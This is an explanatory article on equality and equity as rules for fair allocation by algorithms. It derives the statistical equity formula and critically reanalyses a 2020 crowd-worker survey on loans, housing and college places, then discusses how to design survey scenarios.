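# Equity or Equality: What Online Surveys Show About Public Views of Fair Allocation by Algorithms

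## What do equality and equity mean in these surveys?

Surveys of fair allocation ask ordinary people to judge different ways of dividing something scarce. Psychologists and economists have run them for decades, and computer scientists took them up in the late 2010s, as banks, employers and public agencies came to rely on algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. Researchers usually pay people through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to read a short invented case, called a scenario or vignette, and say how fair each proposed division is. The two most important rules here are equality and equity. Equality, or parity, gives every person or group the same share, or the same chance, in the present decision, regardless of what happened before. Equity gives more now to those who received less or faced obstacles in the past, to make up the difference.

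Suppose Ana and Ben share a vegetable plot and have 12 baskets of vegetables to divide. Ana worked 8 hours and Ben worked 4. Ana cooks for three people, and Ben cooks only for himself. Last year they also harvested 12 baskets, and Ana took 8 and Ben took 4.

| Rule | What decides the shares | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | The number of people | 6 | 6 |
| Equity | Last year's shares | 4 | 8 |
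| Need | Mouths to feed now | 9 | 3 |
| Contribution rule | Hours worked | 8 | 4 |

Equity gives Ben 8 baskets because that brings each gardener's two-year total to 12. It is a form of history-aware allocation, meaning any rule whose present decision depends on how the good was distributed in the past. Equity differs from need, though people often confuse them because both depart from equal shares to help someone who would otherwise go short. In the garden example, Ben does best under equity and worst under need. The two rules agree only when the people who received less before are also those who lack most now.

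### One word for several rules

In social psychology, "equity" has long meant the contribution rule. Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, developed the idea from disputes about wages. A worker weighs inputs, such as effort, training and seniority, against outcomes, such as pay and status, and compares the balance with a co-worker's. If one person works little for low pay while a colleague works hard for high pay, Adams considers the relation equitable. Newcastle University's *Equity Theory* defines equity similarly, as both parties having the same ratio of input to output. Ana's 8 hours for 8 baskets and Ben's 4 hours for 4 baskets are equitable by this definition because both ratios are 1.

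The inputs are whatever the worker believes they are. Adams repeats a story about bank clerks born in Paris who resented earning the same as provincial colleagues for identical work. The clerks thought a Parisian upbringing deserved extra pay, but their employer disagreed. So people can't use the contribution rule to decide what is fair until they agree on what counts as a contribution.

The psychologist Morton Deutsch, whose 1975 article still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, used "equity" only for reward according to performance and treated equality and need as separate norms. *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (Uhde, Schlicker et al., 2020) reports his claim that a group's purpose determines which norm prevails. In his account, performance matters most when people cooperate to produce something, and need matters most when they care for one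 another's welfare.

Policy writers use the word "equity" very differently. *Statistical Equity* (Mehrabi, Huang and Morstatter, 2020) takes its definition from J. R. Schement's 2001 essay on access to libraries, in which equity means distributing resources among groups so as to overcome obstacles and raise their opportunities. *Equality vs. Equity* (Minow, 2021) finds a similar usage in American schools, companies and presidential orders, and describes the cartoon that spread it. Three children of different heights try to watch a ball game over a fence. Under "Equality", each child stands on one box and the smallest can't see the game. Under "Equity", the tallest has no box, the smallest has two, and all three can see. Minow thinks contrasting the two labels does little to clarify real disagreements, and that the words have become "weapons in polarized political arguments".

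The cartoon's labels are another weakness for anyone who wants to survey opinion. Levine notes in *defining equity and equality* that calling something equitable already means calling it fair to that extent, whereas "equality" expresses approval only with a further word such as "fair". Both pictures also show a kind of equality, of boxes in the first and of the height of the children's heads in the second. A questionnaire can avoid hinting at approval by describing the shares without the labels.

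Researchers who study algorithms use both senses of equity. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, working on a service that delivers donated food, defined equity as giving donations to recipients with greater need. Uhde and colleagues, who studied how hospitals and care homes schedule shifts, followed Deutsch in separating equity from need. Under equity, a nurse who has worked many unpopular shifts, such as Christmas Eve, earns more flexibility in return, while a single parent who needs flexibility has a claim under need. The difference can reverse how a reader interprets a finding. None of the three nurses whom Uhde and colleagues interviewed said anything in favour of "equity", but all of them appealed to need when they discussed a concrete conflict over shifts. A reader who knew the word only from the fence cartoon would conclude that the nurses opposed special help for colleagues under strain,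 when they had supported it.

Researchers use "equity" in different senses, often without defining it. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found an explicit definition in only 54 of 202 papers (27%). Some of those definitions are based on need and others on contribution. Others treat equity as a synonym for equality, as when researchers measure "equity of participation" by how evenly the members of a group speak. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) starts from the psychologists' comparison of inputs and outcomes and translates it into equal accuracy for every group. Two surveys that report support for "equity" may therefore have measured different things, and the shares that respondents saw are a better guide than the label.

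### The two formulas

When an algorithm sorts many applicants into accepted and refused, equality becomes a statement about rates. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires that

P(decision | group a) = P(decision | group b),

where "decision" is the favourable outcome and the bar means "given membership of". If 30% of the applicants from one group get a loan, 30% of those from the other must get one too. Past decisions do not appear in the formula.

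Mehrabi and colleagues add them. They take a set D of past decisions and a set M of new ones, and begin with a condition on both together:

P_D(decision | a) × P_D(a) + P_M(decision | a) × P_M(a) = P_D(decision | b) × P_D(b) + P_M(decision | b) × P_M(b).

Each product is the fraction of all cases in a set that belong to the group and received the favourable decision. The authors then assume that the groups are equally large in both sets, so that P(a) and P(b) are always one half. The halves cancel, and what remains is statistical equity:

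past rate of a + new rate of a = past rate of b + new rate of b.

Suppose that 60% of group a and 40% of group b succeeded in the past, and that half of all applicants will succeed this time. The new rates must then be 40% for a and 60% for b, so that each group's past and new rates add up to 100%. Parity would give both groups 50%, which would not offset the past gap of 20 percentage points.

In general, let m be the overall success rate in the new round and g the past gap, meaning the favoured group's rate minus the other's. If the groups are the same size, their new rates must average m and differ by g in the opposite direction. The group that did worse in the past therefore gets a success rate of m + g/2, and the group that did better gets m − g/2.

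If the good is as plentiful as before, the groups swap their old rates. If it has become scarcer, there may be no solution. For example, if past rates were 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points, and only 10% of applicants succeed in the new round, the formula gives the formerly disfavoured group a rate of 30% and the formerly favoured group a rate of minus 10%. Such a round can make up at most 20 points of the gap, and only if the decision-maker refuses every applicant from the formerly favoured group. A second such round would close the remaining 20 points, after which the running totals match and the formula gives equal rates again.

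Adding the rates also gives the past and new sets equal weight, as if they were the same size. Real histories are usually longer than the next batch of decisions. In their experiments, Mehrabi and colleagues used 80% of the records in each dataset as the past and 10% as new cases, and held back the rest for validation. With a past set eight times the size of the new one, predictions that satisfied the formula exactly would still leave seven ninths of the old gap in the combined record.

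In their experiments, past gaps between groups closed slowly under such conditions. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, with one penalty for wrong predictions and another, for statistical equity, on any difference between the groups' totals. They then fed it new cases in small batches and added its predictions to the record after each round. In the Adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, equal weight on the two penalties reduced the gap between women and men in that record from 19.9 points to 17.4 over nine rounds. A parity penalty reduced it to 18.5, and a classifier with neither fairness penalty to 19.8.

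Another limit is that the formula has no term for qualifications, so swapping one member of a group for another doesn't change the totals. The penalty for wrong predictions does take applicants' other features into account, but only to predict what the old record would have contained. The formula also has no term for the cause of the gap, so the correction is the same whether a 20-point difference arose from prejudice or because fewer people in one group met a reasonable requirement.

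The second dataset in those experiments, COMPAS, shows the problem. It covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the classifier predicts whether a person will re-offend within two years. To equalise the totals, the classifier must predict more re-offending for whichever sex re-offended less in the record, even though nobody allocated re-offending to women and men. The formula makes sense only where the past figures describe a good that somebody handed out, and even then using it requires a separate argument that the old shares were wrong.

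### Why should past shares matter?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between end-result principles, which judge a distribution by its pattern of shares, and historical principles, which judge it by how it came about. Equality in the present decision is an end-result principle. It appeals because no claimant has a better claim than the others unless there is some reason to prefer one. Deutsch expected people to favour equality when they mainly want to stay on good terms.

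Equity depends on last year's shares, but that does not by itself make it a historical principle in Nozick's sense. He classed a rule that gives someone more now to make up for an earlier shortfall as an end-result principle spread over time, because it still depends only on who had how much and when. In the garden example, Ana may have taken 8 baskets last year because she had again done two thirds of the work and the two had agreed to divide the harvest by hours, or she may have stolen 2 of them from Ben's shed. Statistical equity gives Ben the same compensation in both cases, while on Nozick's view he has a claim only if Ana stole from him.

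The claim then falls under his principle of rectification, which says that people who hold less because of a past injustice are owed repair. This is the strongest basis for equity, but also the most demanding, because it requires evidence that a wrong occurred and some estimate of what people would have held without it. If a group rate is used in place of individual losses, the argument also requires a reason to compensate this year's applicants for refusals that other people suffered.

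Equity can be justified even when nobody has done wrong. Luck egalitarians, as Miller explains in *Needs-Based Justice*, hold that nobody should be worse off than others unless they are responsible for it. On this view, Ben has a claim on this year's harvest if frost killed his half of the plot last year, even though Ana did nothing wrong, but not if he lost his baskets at cards. The reason for the shortfall matters here too, so respondents have to assume a cause when a scenario mentions a past gap without explaining it.

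The contribution rule is based on desert, the idea that people should get back what they put in. It is historical because it depends on what people did. Nozick still rejected it, along with every other formula that distributes "to each according to" a single measure, because he argued that free exchange will upset any such pattern. The need rule is based on how urgently people need what they lack. Miller notes that libertarians like Nozick regard help for the needy as charity unless a violation of rights caused the need.

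Lay opinion does give weight to need. Miller describes a 1984 experiment in which Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked people to divide grapefruit and avocados between two recipients. When the fruit supplied vitamins, respondents overwhelmingly chose the division that gave both recipients the same amount of vitamin. When the same numbers stood for pleasure, so that the claims rested on taste rather than need, the most popular division gave one recipient twice as much as the other.

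### Why computer scientists began asking the public

Researchers could not use mathematics to settle which of these rules an algorithm should follow. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, report that there were more than 20 formal definitions of fairness by 2018, some of them incompatible with one another. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, tested division algorithms that were mathematically guaranteed to be fair, but about a third of participants judged the results less than fair, often because the algorithms did not account for the several ideas of fairness that people held. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, still treat this gap as unsolved and argue that people will not trust or accept a system they consider unjust, though so far they offer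 a framework without data. Miller's philosophical case for asking the public is that principles meant to guide conduct must connect with beliefs people already have, and that philosophers, who are far more liberal than the general population, may mistake their own convictions for self-evident truths. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018) surveyed the public on rival ways of dividing loan money, and Mehrabi and colleagues followed its example by asking 150 Mechanical Turk workers to compare parity with equity in four scenarios.

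## What did the 2020 survey ask, and why did equity win twice and lose twice?

The 150 workers who took the survey by Mehrabi and colleagues chose between equality and equity four times. Most preferred equity when they compared two pictures and when they divided student loans. Most preferred equality when they divided subsidised houses and college places. Mehrabi and colleagues concluded that the more popular rule depends on the situation, and the counts support that conclusion. But the four cases differ in so many ways that we cannot tell from the counts which difference changed people's choices.

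### The questionnaire and the counts

In each case the workers rated both solutions for fairness from 0 to 4, where 0 meant completely unfair, 2 meant neither fair nor unfair, and 4 meant completely fair. They then picked the solution they would prefer and typed a reason, which they were warned they had to give to get paid. The survey ended with a sanity check, a question with a known right answer that helps researchers find and remove people who are not reading. The question was how fair it would be for the researchers to withhold the worker's payment for the survey.

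The questions identify the pictures by letter and the written solutions by number, and do not use the words "equality" or "equity". This was sensible because "equity" already sounds like praise. The final question in each case asks which solution the worker would "prefer", so the counts measure preferences, which may differ from judgements of fairness.

| Case | Equality option | Equity option | Chose equality | Chose equity | 95% interval for equity |
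|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | Same resources for each of three groups | Resources matched to what each group lacks | 16 | 134 (89%) | 83–93% |
| $21,000 in student loans | $7,000 each | $5,000, $6,000 and $10,000 | 35 | 115 (77%) | 69–83% |
| 100 subsidised houses | 50 for each group | 80 for people of colour, 20 for white families | 91 | 59 (39%) | 32–47% |
| 4 college places | 2 for each group | 3 for first-generation students, 1 for the others | 106 | 44 (29%) | 23–37% |

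The authors published only the counts. The intervals come from applying Wilson's method, a standard formula for the margin of error of a percentage, to those counts. None of the four intervals includes 50%, so chance differences in which workers took the task are unlikely to explain any of the majorities. The intervals account only for that kind of chance. If Mechanical Turk workers think differently from other people, the true figure for the public could lie well outside them.

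Because every worker answered all four questions, the totals show that most workers did not choose the same rule every time. For the pictures, 134 workers chose equity, and for the college places, 106 chose equality. Those numbers add up to 240, which is 90 more than the number of workers, so at least 90 people did both. By the same arithmetic, at least 56 people chose equity for the loans and equality for the houses.

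The drop of 56 people from the loans to the houses is too large to put down to chance, no matter which people switched. The drop of 15 from the houses to the college places is harder to judge, because the published totals don't show how many people switched. If all 44 who chose equity for the college places had also chosen it for the houses, only 15 people switched, all in the same direction, which would almost never happen by chance. If nobody chose equity in both cases, 59 people switched one way and 44 the other, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

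### The pictures

The two pictures show three groups, coloured blue, purple and yellow. In one, every group gets the same resources, which the authors describe as too much for some members and too little for others. In the other, each group gets what it needs to reach its goal. The cartoon in which three children try to watch a ball game over a fence illustrates the same idea.

Mehrabi and colleagues print the formula for statistical equity beside the equity picture. In the formula, each group's past rate and new rate add up to the same total. In the fence cartoon, a child's height would stand for the past rate and the boxes for the new one. A viewer who has not read the paper is unlikely to see it that way, because the children's heights did not come from an earlier allocation. The viewer sees three children who need different amounts of help now. A vote for the equity picture therefore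 supports helping according to need at least as much as making up past shortfalls.

In the cartoon that Minow describes, equity also leaves no child worse off, because the tall child can still see after giving up a box. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why philosophers hate that 'equity' meme*, calls the problem zero-sum, because there are only three boxes and one child's extra box must come from another child. But the children want boxes only for the view, and one child can gain a view without another losing theirs.

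Heath has other complaints that bear on the survey. He objects that the boxes have no owner or origin. If everyone had brought their own box to a party, he points out, taking one away by force would raise many objections. He also thinks the picture is a bad model for affirmative action. The people who share it mean the short child's height to represent structural disadvantage, but others may read it as a lack of ability.

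Readers' comments on one popular version of the drawing, in the Interaction Institute for Social Change's *Illustrating Equality vs. Equity* (2016), show how quickly the judgement changes when someone adds a history that fits the picture. One reader argues that the ballpark stands on land taken from the families outside the fence. Another imagines that each person had built and paid for his own box before someone took it from him.

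According to Neatorama's *The Evolution of an Accidental Meme* (2016), Craig Froehle made the original cartoon in PowerPoint shortly after the 2012 US elections, during a dispute with a conservative activist, to explain why equal opportunity alone did not satisfy him as a goal. The Institute now offers its own version free for workshops and classrooms. Some of the 150 workers had probably already seen the cartoon and learned which answer its users expect. An 89% result for equity is about what one would expect from a drawing made to persuade, and it is weak evidence of how people treat past allocations.

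### The student loans

In the loan case, three equally qualified students each owe $10,000 in tuition for a semester, and their school can lend $21,000 in total. Student A has a $5,000 scholarship, student B has a $4,000 scholarship, and student C has none. The equality option lends $7,000 to each student. The equity option lends $5,000 to A, $6,000 to B and $10,000 to C.

The equity option makes up for past shares, as the definition requires, because each student's old scholarship and new loan add up to $10,000. But tuition is also $10,000, so the student who received least before needs most now, and dividing the money by equity or by need gives the same three loans. The 115 workers who chose this option may have wanted to make up for C's missing scholarship or just to see everyone's tuition paid.

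The equal split also wastes money, because A would get $2,000 more than the remaining bill and B $1,000 more. That extra $3,000 is the amount C would be short, and C might have to leave without it.

Almost any sensible rule leads to the equity option here. The three students ask for $5,000, $6,000 and $10,000, which add up to the $21,000 the school has to lend. The only way to lend it all without giving anyone more than they asked for is to meet each request in full. Even a strict egalitarian who paid out the money in equal instalments, stopping for each student once that student's tuition was covered, would reach the same result. A worker could therefore prefer the option that the authors count as equity without caring about the past or rejecting equality as an ideal.

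Because the money is a loan, the answers are even less likely to measure a wish to compensate. Students must repay a loan but not a scholarship, so however the school divides the $21,000, A ends up paying $5,000 of the tuition and C pays all $10,000. The larger loan lets C enrol, which matters a great deal, but it does not reduce A's original advantage. The school would have to give C a grant to offset that.

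The 35 workers who preferred equal loans may have answered carefully. Scholarships often reward achievement, and some workers may have thought it wrong to lend A less for having won one. Although the questionnaire describes the students' qualifications as identical, it doesn't explain why only two of the three got scholarships.

### The subsidised houses

The housing case has the clearest history. A government awards 100 subsidised houses to families every year. In previous years, 80 went to white families ("Caucasian" in the questionnaire) and 20 to people of colour, although the two groups applied in equal numbers. This year, the equality option gives 50 houses to each group, while the equity option gives 80 to people of colour and 20 to white families "to compensate for previous years".

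This is the only one of the four cases in which past shares are the only reason to choose the equity option. Nothing in the description suggests that one group of applicants needs houses more than the other, and no house would stand empty under either plan. The split also matches the formula for statistical equity, which swaps the groups' old rates when the supply stays the same.

However, the formula equalises the total number of houses each group has received only if the government had favoured white families for a single year. Each group would then have received 100 houses after two years. If the government had favoured white families for five years, they would have received 400 houses and people of colour 100. One reversed year would bring the totals to 420 and 180, narrowing the gap from 300 to 240. The questionnaire does not specify the number of years, so workers who wanted full compensation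 could not tell how much of it the equity option would deliver.

Only 59 of the 150 chose it. One possible reason is that the option distributes houses by race, which many Americans oppose whatever the purpose. Another is that it may compensate the wrong people. In the loan case, C, who went without a scholarship, gets the larger loan. In the housing case, the families of colour who receive houses this year may not be the ones the government turned down before, and the white families who now miss out may not have gained anything from the earlier discrimination. A worker could believe that the earlier victims deserve compensation and still reject this option.

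Equity also has a drawback here that it lacked in the pictures and the loans, because each additional family that gets a house replaces another that wanted one. Compared with equal shares, equity moves 30 houses from white families to families of colour. If 200 families apply from each group, a white family's chance of getting a house falls from 25% to 10%, while the chance for a family of colour rises from 25% to 40%.

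The equality option also changed the old system. It raised the number of houses for people of colour from 20 to 50 and ended the imbalance from this year on, so workers who thought the old system unjust could choose equal shares as their remedy. They could not choose something in between, such as a 60/40 split over three years, which would make up for one year at 80/20.

The questionnaire also gives no cause for the old imbalance, so workers had to assume one. Equal numbers of applicants hint at discrimination, but officials might instead have ranked families by income or size. Because the question combines all these features, the 39% for equity does not cleanly measure how many workers favour making up for past shares.

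### The college places

A college has four places left and ten applicants with identical qualifications, five of whom would be the first generation of their family to attend college. The equality option admits two first-generation applicants and two others, so every applicant has a 40% chance. The equity option admits three first-generation applicants and one other, which gives first-generation applicants a 60% chance and the rest 20%.

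The questionnaire mentions no earlier admissions, so the formula for statistical equity can't be applied. It would produce rates of 60% and 20% only if the college had previously admitted the other group at a rate 40 points higher than first-generation applicants. If the parents' education is treated as the past allocation, the past rate is 0% for the first-generation group and 100% for the rest, and the formula gives new rates of 90% and minus 10%. The closest the college could get is to give all four places to first-generation applicants. The authors therefore chose the size of the preference in the 3/1 split, and it does not follow from their definition of equity.

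The case also gives workers little reason to depart from equal shares. In the housing case, they read about an 80/20 history and a plan to compensate for it. Here they learn only that some applicants' parents did not go to college, and they must imagine for themselves what obstacles those applicants faced. The applicants' identical qualifications can support either answer. One worker may think equal records deserve equal chances, while another may think a student who achieved the same record with less help at home shows more promise.

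National polls suggest that Americans are less hostile to the underlying idea than the 29% for equity implies. Pew Research Center's *As courts weigh affirmative action, grades and test scores seen as top…* reports a March 2022 survey of 10,441 adults, recruited by random sampling of home addresses. In it, 18% said being the first in the family to attend college should be a major factor in admissions, 28% said it should be a minor one, and 54% said it should not count. In New America's *Americans’ Perspectives on College Admissions Factors*, which draws on the organisation's annual higher education survey, 59% thought it should be considered.

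Neither poll attached numbers to the preference. That may explain part of the difference, because people can approve of a factor in general but object when they see that it cuts someone else's chance to 20%. On a strict reading, the 46% in Pew's survey who would count first-generation status should have preferred 3/1 to 2/2, because even a minor factor breaks the tie when all other qualifications are identical. But the surveys also used different samples, dates and wording, and the two national polls differ by 13 points on nearly the same subject.

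Pew's results also make it less likely that race alone explains the housing result. Roughly three quarters of its respondents said that race or ethnicity should not be a factor in admissions, so race was a less popular ground for preference than first-generation status. Yet equity did somewhat better among the 150 workers when it favoured people of colour than when it favoured first-generation students. The 80/20 history may have restored some of the support that equity lost when race was mentioned. This is only a guess, because housing differs from college admissions and the 15-person difference may be due to chance.

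Both school cases hold qualifications equal, so the survey cannot show whether respondents would choose equity over merit when the two conflict. The public cares most about merit in admissions. In Pew's survey, 93% wanted high school grades to count, including 61% who wanted them to be a major factor.

### What the authors left unreported

Mehrabi and colleagues do not say how many workers failed the sanity check, or which answers counted as failing. The choices in each case add up to 150, the number of workers they recruited. Perhaps everyone passed, or the researchers replaced those who failed, or they counted only those who passed as recruits. The totals may instead include workers who failed, in which case random clicking would have pulled every count towards an even split.

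They also don't report the workers' age, sex, race, education, politics or country. This could matter a good deal, especially in the college case. Pew Research Center found that 58% of Democrats and Democratic leaners wanted first-generation status to count in admissions, compared with 32% of Republicans and Republican leaners. At those rates, support would be about 50% in a sample that is 70% Democratic and about 40% in one that is 70% Republican. Answers to the other sensitive question differed by race, with 79% of white adults saying that race should play no part in admissions, compared with 59% of black adults.

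The paper also does not report whether the options or the cases were shuffled. In the questionnaire printed in the appendix, the equality option comes first in all three written cases, and the equality picture is on the left in the paper's figure. Support for equity falls in the order in which the cases appear, from 134 to 115, 59 and 44. If everyone saw that order, some of the decline could come from tired workers clicking on the first answer. Fatigue is a poor explanation for a drop of 56 between two neighbouring questions, but it might account for some of the drop of 15 between the last two. The order could also have raised support for equity, if workers who had just praised the equity picture tried to be consistent in the cases that followed.

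The paper reports statistical significance tests for its classifiers but not for the survey. It charts the fairness ratings without giving averages, so a reader cannot tell whether the workers who chose one option thought the other was unfair or merely second best.

The workers' written reasons would be the most useful evidence, because they could show whether those who chose loans of $5,000, $6,000 and $10,000 were thinking of C's missing scholarship or C's unpaid tuition. The authors say they analysed all the reasons and found a wide range of perspectives, but they quote none and give no categories. They refer readers to their public code repository for the data.

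### Does support for equity depend on the context?

The authors explain the split by saying that fairness is subjective and that people may view the same case differently. They offer statistical equity as an additional definition for situations in which people want it, and stress that a considerable minority chose equity even where it lost. The counts support these modest claims. At least 90 workers changed their choice between the pictures and the college places, and 39% and 29% chose equity in the two cases where it lost.

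Two of the paper's stronger claims are harder to accept. It reports support for the principle of affirmative action, but majorities rejected equity in the two cases most like affirmative action, the houses and the college places. It also claims in its conclusion to have shown that equity appeals to a wide audience, but the respondents were 150 crowd workers of unknown background, and equity appealed to them most when it left nobody worse off.

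Equity did no better in the cases that describe a past allocation, although it should have if past shares had driven people's choices. Workers chose equity in 174 of 300 decisions (58%) in the loan and housing cases, which have such a history, and in 178 of 300 (59%) in the picture and college cases, which do not. Other features of the cases match the results much better.

| | Pictures | Loans | Houses | College places |
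|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past allocation described | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| People fully served under equality | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 100 families | 4 students |
| People fully served under equity | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100 families | 4 students |
| Equity costs someone a thing they could use | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Social group named | None | None | Race | Parents' education |
| Majority choice | Equity | Equity | Equality | Equality |

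The entries for the pictures assume that each works like the fence cartoon, where equal boxes leave one of three children without a view. Equity won the two cases where it served everyone and equality left somebody out, and it lost the two where both rules served the same number of people and differed only in whom they served.

The majority may therefore have applied one rule throughout: help as many people as possible to get what they need, and where that does not settle the matter, give equal shares. If so, the context changed which option satisfied the rule, while the workers' idea of fairness stayed the same. It would then be misleading to call their answers subjective, or to conclude that people favour compensation for past shortfalls in some settings and oppose it in others.

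Other explanations would produce the same four majorities. Workers may have objected to taking a useful thing from anyone, or to dividing goods between named social groups. Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. The housing case is the closest test of whether past shares should count when present need does not favour either side. Equity got 39% there, but the question also asked people to approve of dividing houses by race.

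## How can a scenario be built so that it tests one thing at a time?

The four cases in the 2020 survey differed in too many ways to show which feature determined people's answers. A researcher can find this out by writing several versions of one case that differ in a single feature and giving each version to different people. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) used this method in *On Dividing Justly*, decades before computer scientists began surveying the public.

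### The fruit problem

In their case, which Miller cites as evidence that people give weight to need, two men, Jones and Smith, must share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly. Doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Both men care only about the vitamin, and they cannot trade afterwards. Of 163 respondents, 82% gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith the other 4 and all the avocados, so that each man got 800 milligrams.

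Other respondents read a version of the same problem that was about tastes. Jones now detests avocados but will pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit, and Smith will pay up to $0.50 a pound for either fruit. The arithmetic is the same, yet only 28% of 122 people chose the division that 82% of the earlier group had chosen. The most popular answer, chosen by 35%, gave Jones every grapefruit and Smith every avocado, which produces the largest total satisfaction but leaves Jones with twice as much satisfaction as Smith.

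The division that 82% chose fits two rules, so the result doesn't show which one people were following. It gives the worse-off man as much vitamin as possible. It also gives each man two thirds of what he would get from eating all the fruit himself, which is how one well-known theory of bargaining would divide the fruit. To separate the two rules, Yaari and Bar-Hillel lowered Smith's yield to 20 milligrams per fruit. Under the bargaining rule, Jones still gets 8 grapefruit, but giving the worse-off man as much vitamin as possible now means giving Jones 4 and Smith 8, so that each gets 400 milligrams. Among 146 new respondents, 82% chose the 4–8 division and 7% chose 8–4.

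| What the numbers describe | Smith's number | Respondents | Chose the best equal outcome | Gave Jones all the grapefruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% |
| Tastes | 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% |
| Vitamins | 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% |
| Tastes | 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% |

Respondents compensated Smith for a poor metabolism but not for a weak appetite. But when his yield fell to 9.1 milligrams, so that an equal split of vitamins would leave Jones only 2 grapefruit, support for that split dropped to 38% of 52 people.

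Small changes to the story could affect people's choices even when it was still about need and the men could achieve the same combinations of benefits. In one version, Jones needed some avocado to absorb the vitamin in his grapefruit, and Smith had no use for grapefruit. Support for equal benefits fell to 37% of 110 people. Slightly more, 38%, gave Jones all the grapefruit and each man six avocados, although this left Jones with twice Smith's benefit. Avocados were the only fruit both men could use, so splitting them equally may have seemed fair in itself.

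Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, who found a single problem at the end of their entrance examination. Many probably thought it was part of the test and looked for a correct solution, although lecture audiences gave similar answers. Respondents could also write in their own division, but hardly anyone did, except in one case where the researchers had mistakenly listed unsuitable options and a majority wrote in something else.

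Even the switch from vitamins to tastes changed more than one thing. It replaced milligrams with dollars and a doctor's finding with a shopper's preference. Two people's vitamin intakes are easy to compare, but equal willingness to pay may not mean equal enjoyment, so some respondents may have abandoned equality because they could not tell what it required. Bar-Hillel (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, adds that real problems are not clearly identified as matters of need or taste, which makes it hard to predict what people will find just.

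### From a rule to an outcome

To build such a case, researchers first choose the good to be allocated. They can divide fruit or money into almost any shares, but a house or a college place must go to one applicant or another. For goods that can't be divided, equality has to mean equal numbers for each group or equal chances for each person. The number of items available also limits how finely researchers can vary the shares. Among splits that don't disadvantage first-generation applicants, four college places allow only 2/2, 3/1 and 4/0, while 100 houses allow steps of one percentage point.

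The researcher then fixes how much each person needs and states who received what in the past, for how long, who decided this, and why. Otherwise respondents will make their own assumptions about these details.

Next, the researcher turns each rule into a concrete outcome, because respondents judge what people get and may never think of the rule behind it. If two rules produce the same outcome, a vote for it doesn't show which rule the respondent prefers. In the garden example, the four rules produced different outcomes, but if Ana had cooked for one person and Ben for two, dividing the baskets by need would have given them 4 and 8, the same as equity.

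The student loan scenario in the 2020 survey had this flaw, which different numbers would remove. Suppose the three students take courses with different fees, so that after scholarships of $5,000, $4,000 and nothing, each still has $7,000 to pay. The school has $12,000 to give in grants. Dividing the money equally and dividing it by need would both give each student $4,000. Dividing it equitably would give them $2,000, $3,000 and $7,000, bringing each student's total aid to $7,000. A respondent who chooses the equitable division cares about the earlier scholarships for some reason other than present need, which is the same for all three students.

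The last step is to hold everything else constant. The survey in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* described two loan applicants as "identical in every way, except their race and loan repayment rates", but readers may still imagine other differences. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, tested how often this happens. They told 3,080 Mechanical Turk workers about a country building nuclear weapons and varied whether it was a democracy. Workers who read that it was a democracy were also more likely to assume that it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Any difference in their support for an attack could have come from those assumptions.

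Asking people to think about the situation in general terms did not help. Adding facts about trade and alliances reduced the differences in what people assumed about those subjects, but not about religion or race. A story in which chance decided the outcome worked best. In it, an assassin's bullet either killed the president and the army took over, or only wounded him and democracy survived. A lottery can serve the same purpose in an allocation scenario, because readers can't infer anything about the winners from its result.

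Race is harder to isolate because a believable scenario can't assign it by lottery. When Dafoe and colleagues varied whether a welfare applicant was called Emily or Latoya, including a report on the applicant's work reduced the differences in what readers assumed about her. Readers still made different guesses, depending on her name, about whether she had grown up poor and would soon have another child.

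How much respondents know about other people's shares can also affect their answers. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), participants saw either only their own share and its value to them, or other people's as well, and which version they saw affected how fair they thought the division was.

### Testing several features at once

A factorial design tests several features together by using every combination of their settings. Two features with two settings each make four versions, and four such features make 16. Because each setting of one feature appears equally often with every setting of the others, every comparison can use all the respondents. When there are too many combinations to cover, researchers can use a conjoint design, which picks combinations at random. Respondents typically choose between two invented people, and the researcher calculates how often they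 choose people with each attribute.

*Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021) combined the two designs in a survey of 747 American workers on Mechanical Turk. The factorial part varied four factors, each with two levels. The setting was either social work or the COVID-19 pandemic, and the stakes were either high or low. Together, setting and stakes determined which of four services was involved: housing, a small college stipend, life-saving treatment or relief from mild discomfort. Respondents either gave the service to one of two people or took it away from one of them, and the question either asked what was "most fair" or did not mention fairness.

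Each worker saw one of the 16 versions with ten random pairs of invented people. These people varied in age, race, occupation, criminal record, health, upbringing, politics and whether they had children, which allowed 25,920 different profiles. If an attribute made no difference, people with it would be chosen 50% of the time.

Some attributes had completely different effects depending on the service. Workers favoured older people for housing and pain relief but younger people for stipends and life-saving treatment. Seventy-year-olds won the stipend only about 40% of the time. Other attributes had the same effect for every service. Parents did better than people without children, and people with no criminal record did better than people with a violent one. Race made little difference, apart from a slight advantage for black people for stipends.

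Upbringing comes closest to testing equity, because growing up poor is a past disadvantage. Workers took upbringing into account for housing but not for COVID treatment. Democrats chose people who had grown up poor almost 10% more often than people who had grown up upper class, while Republicans showed no significant difference.

The wording of the question mattered less. Hannan and colleagues tested the two wording changes separately for each service and found significant effects in three of the eight tests. Only one, the difference between giving and taking away a college stipend, remains significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. Mentioning fairness made little difference to whom workers chose.

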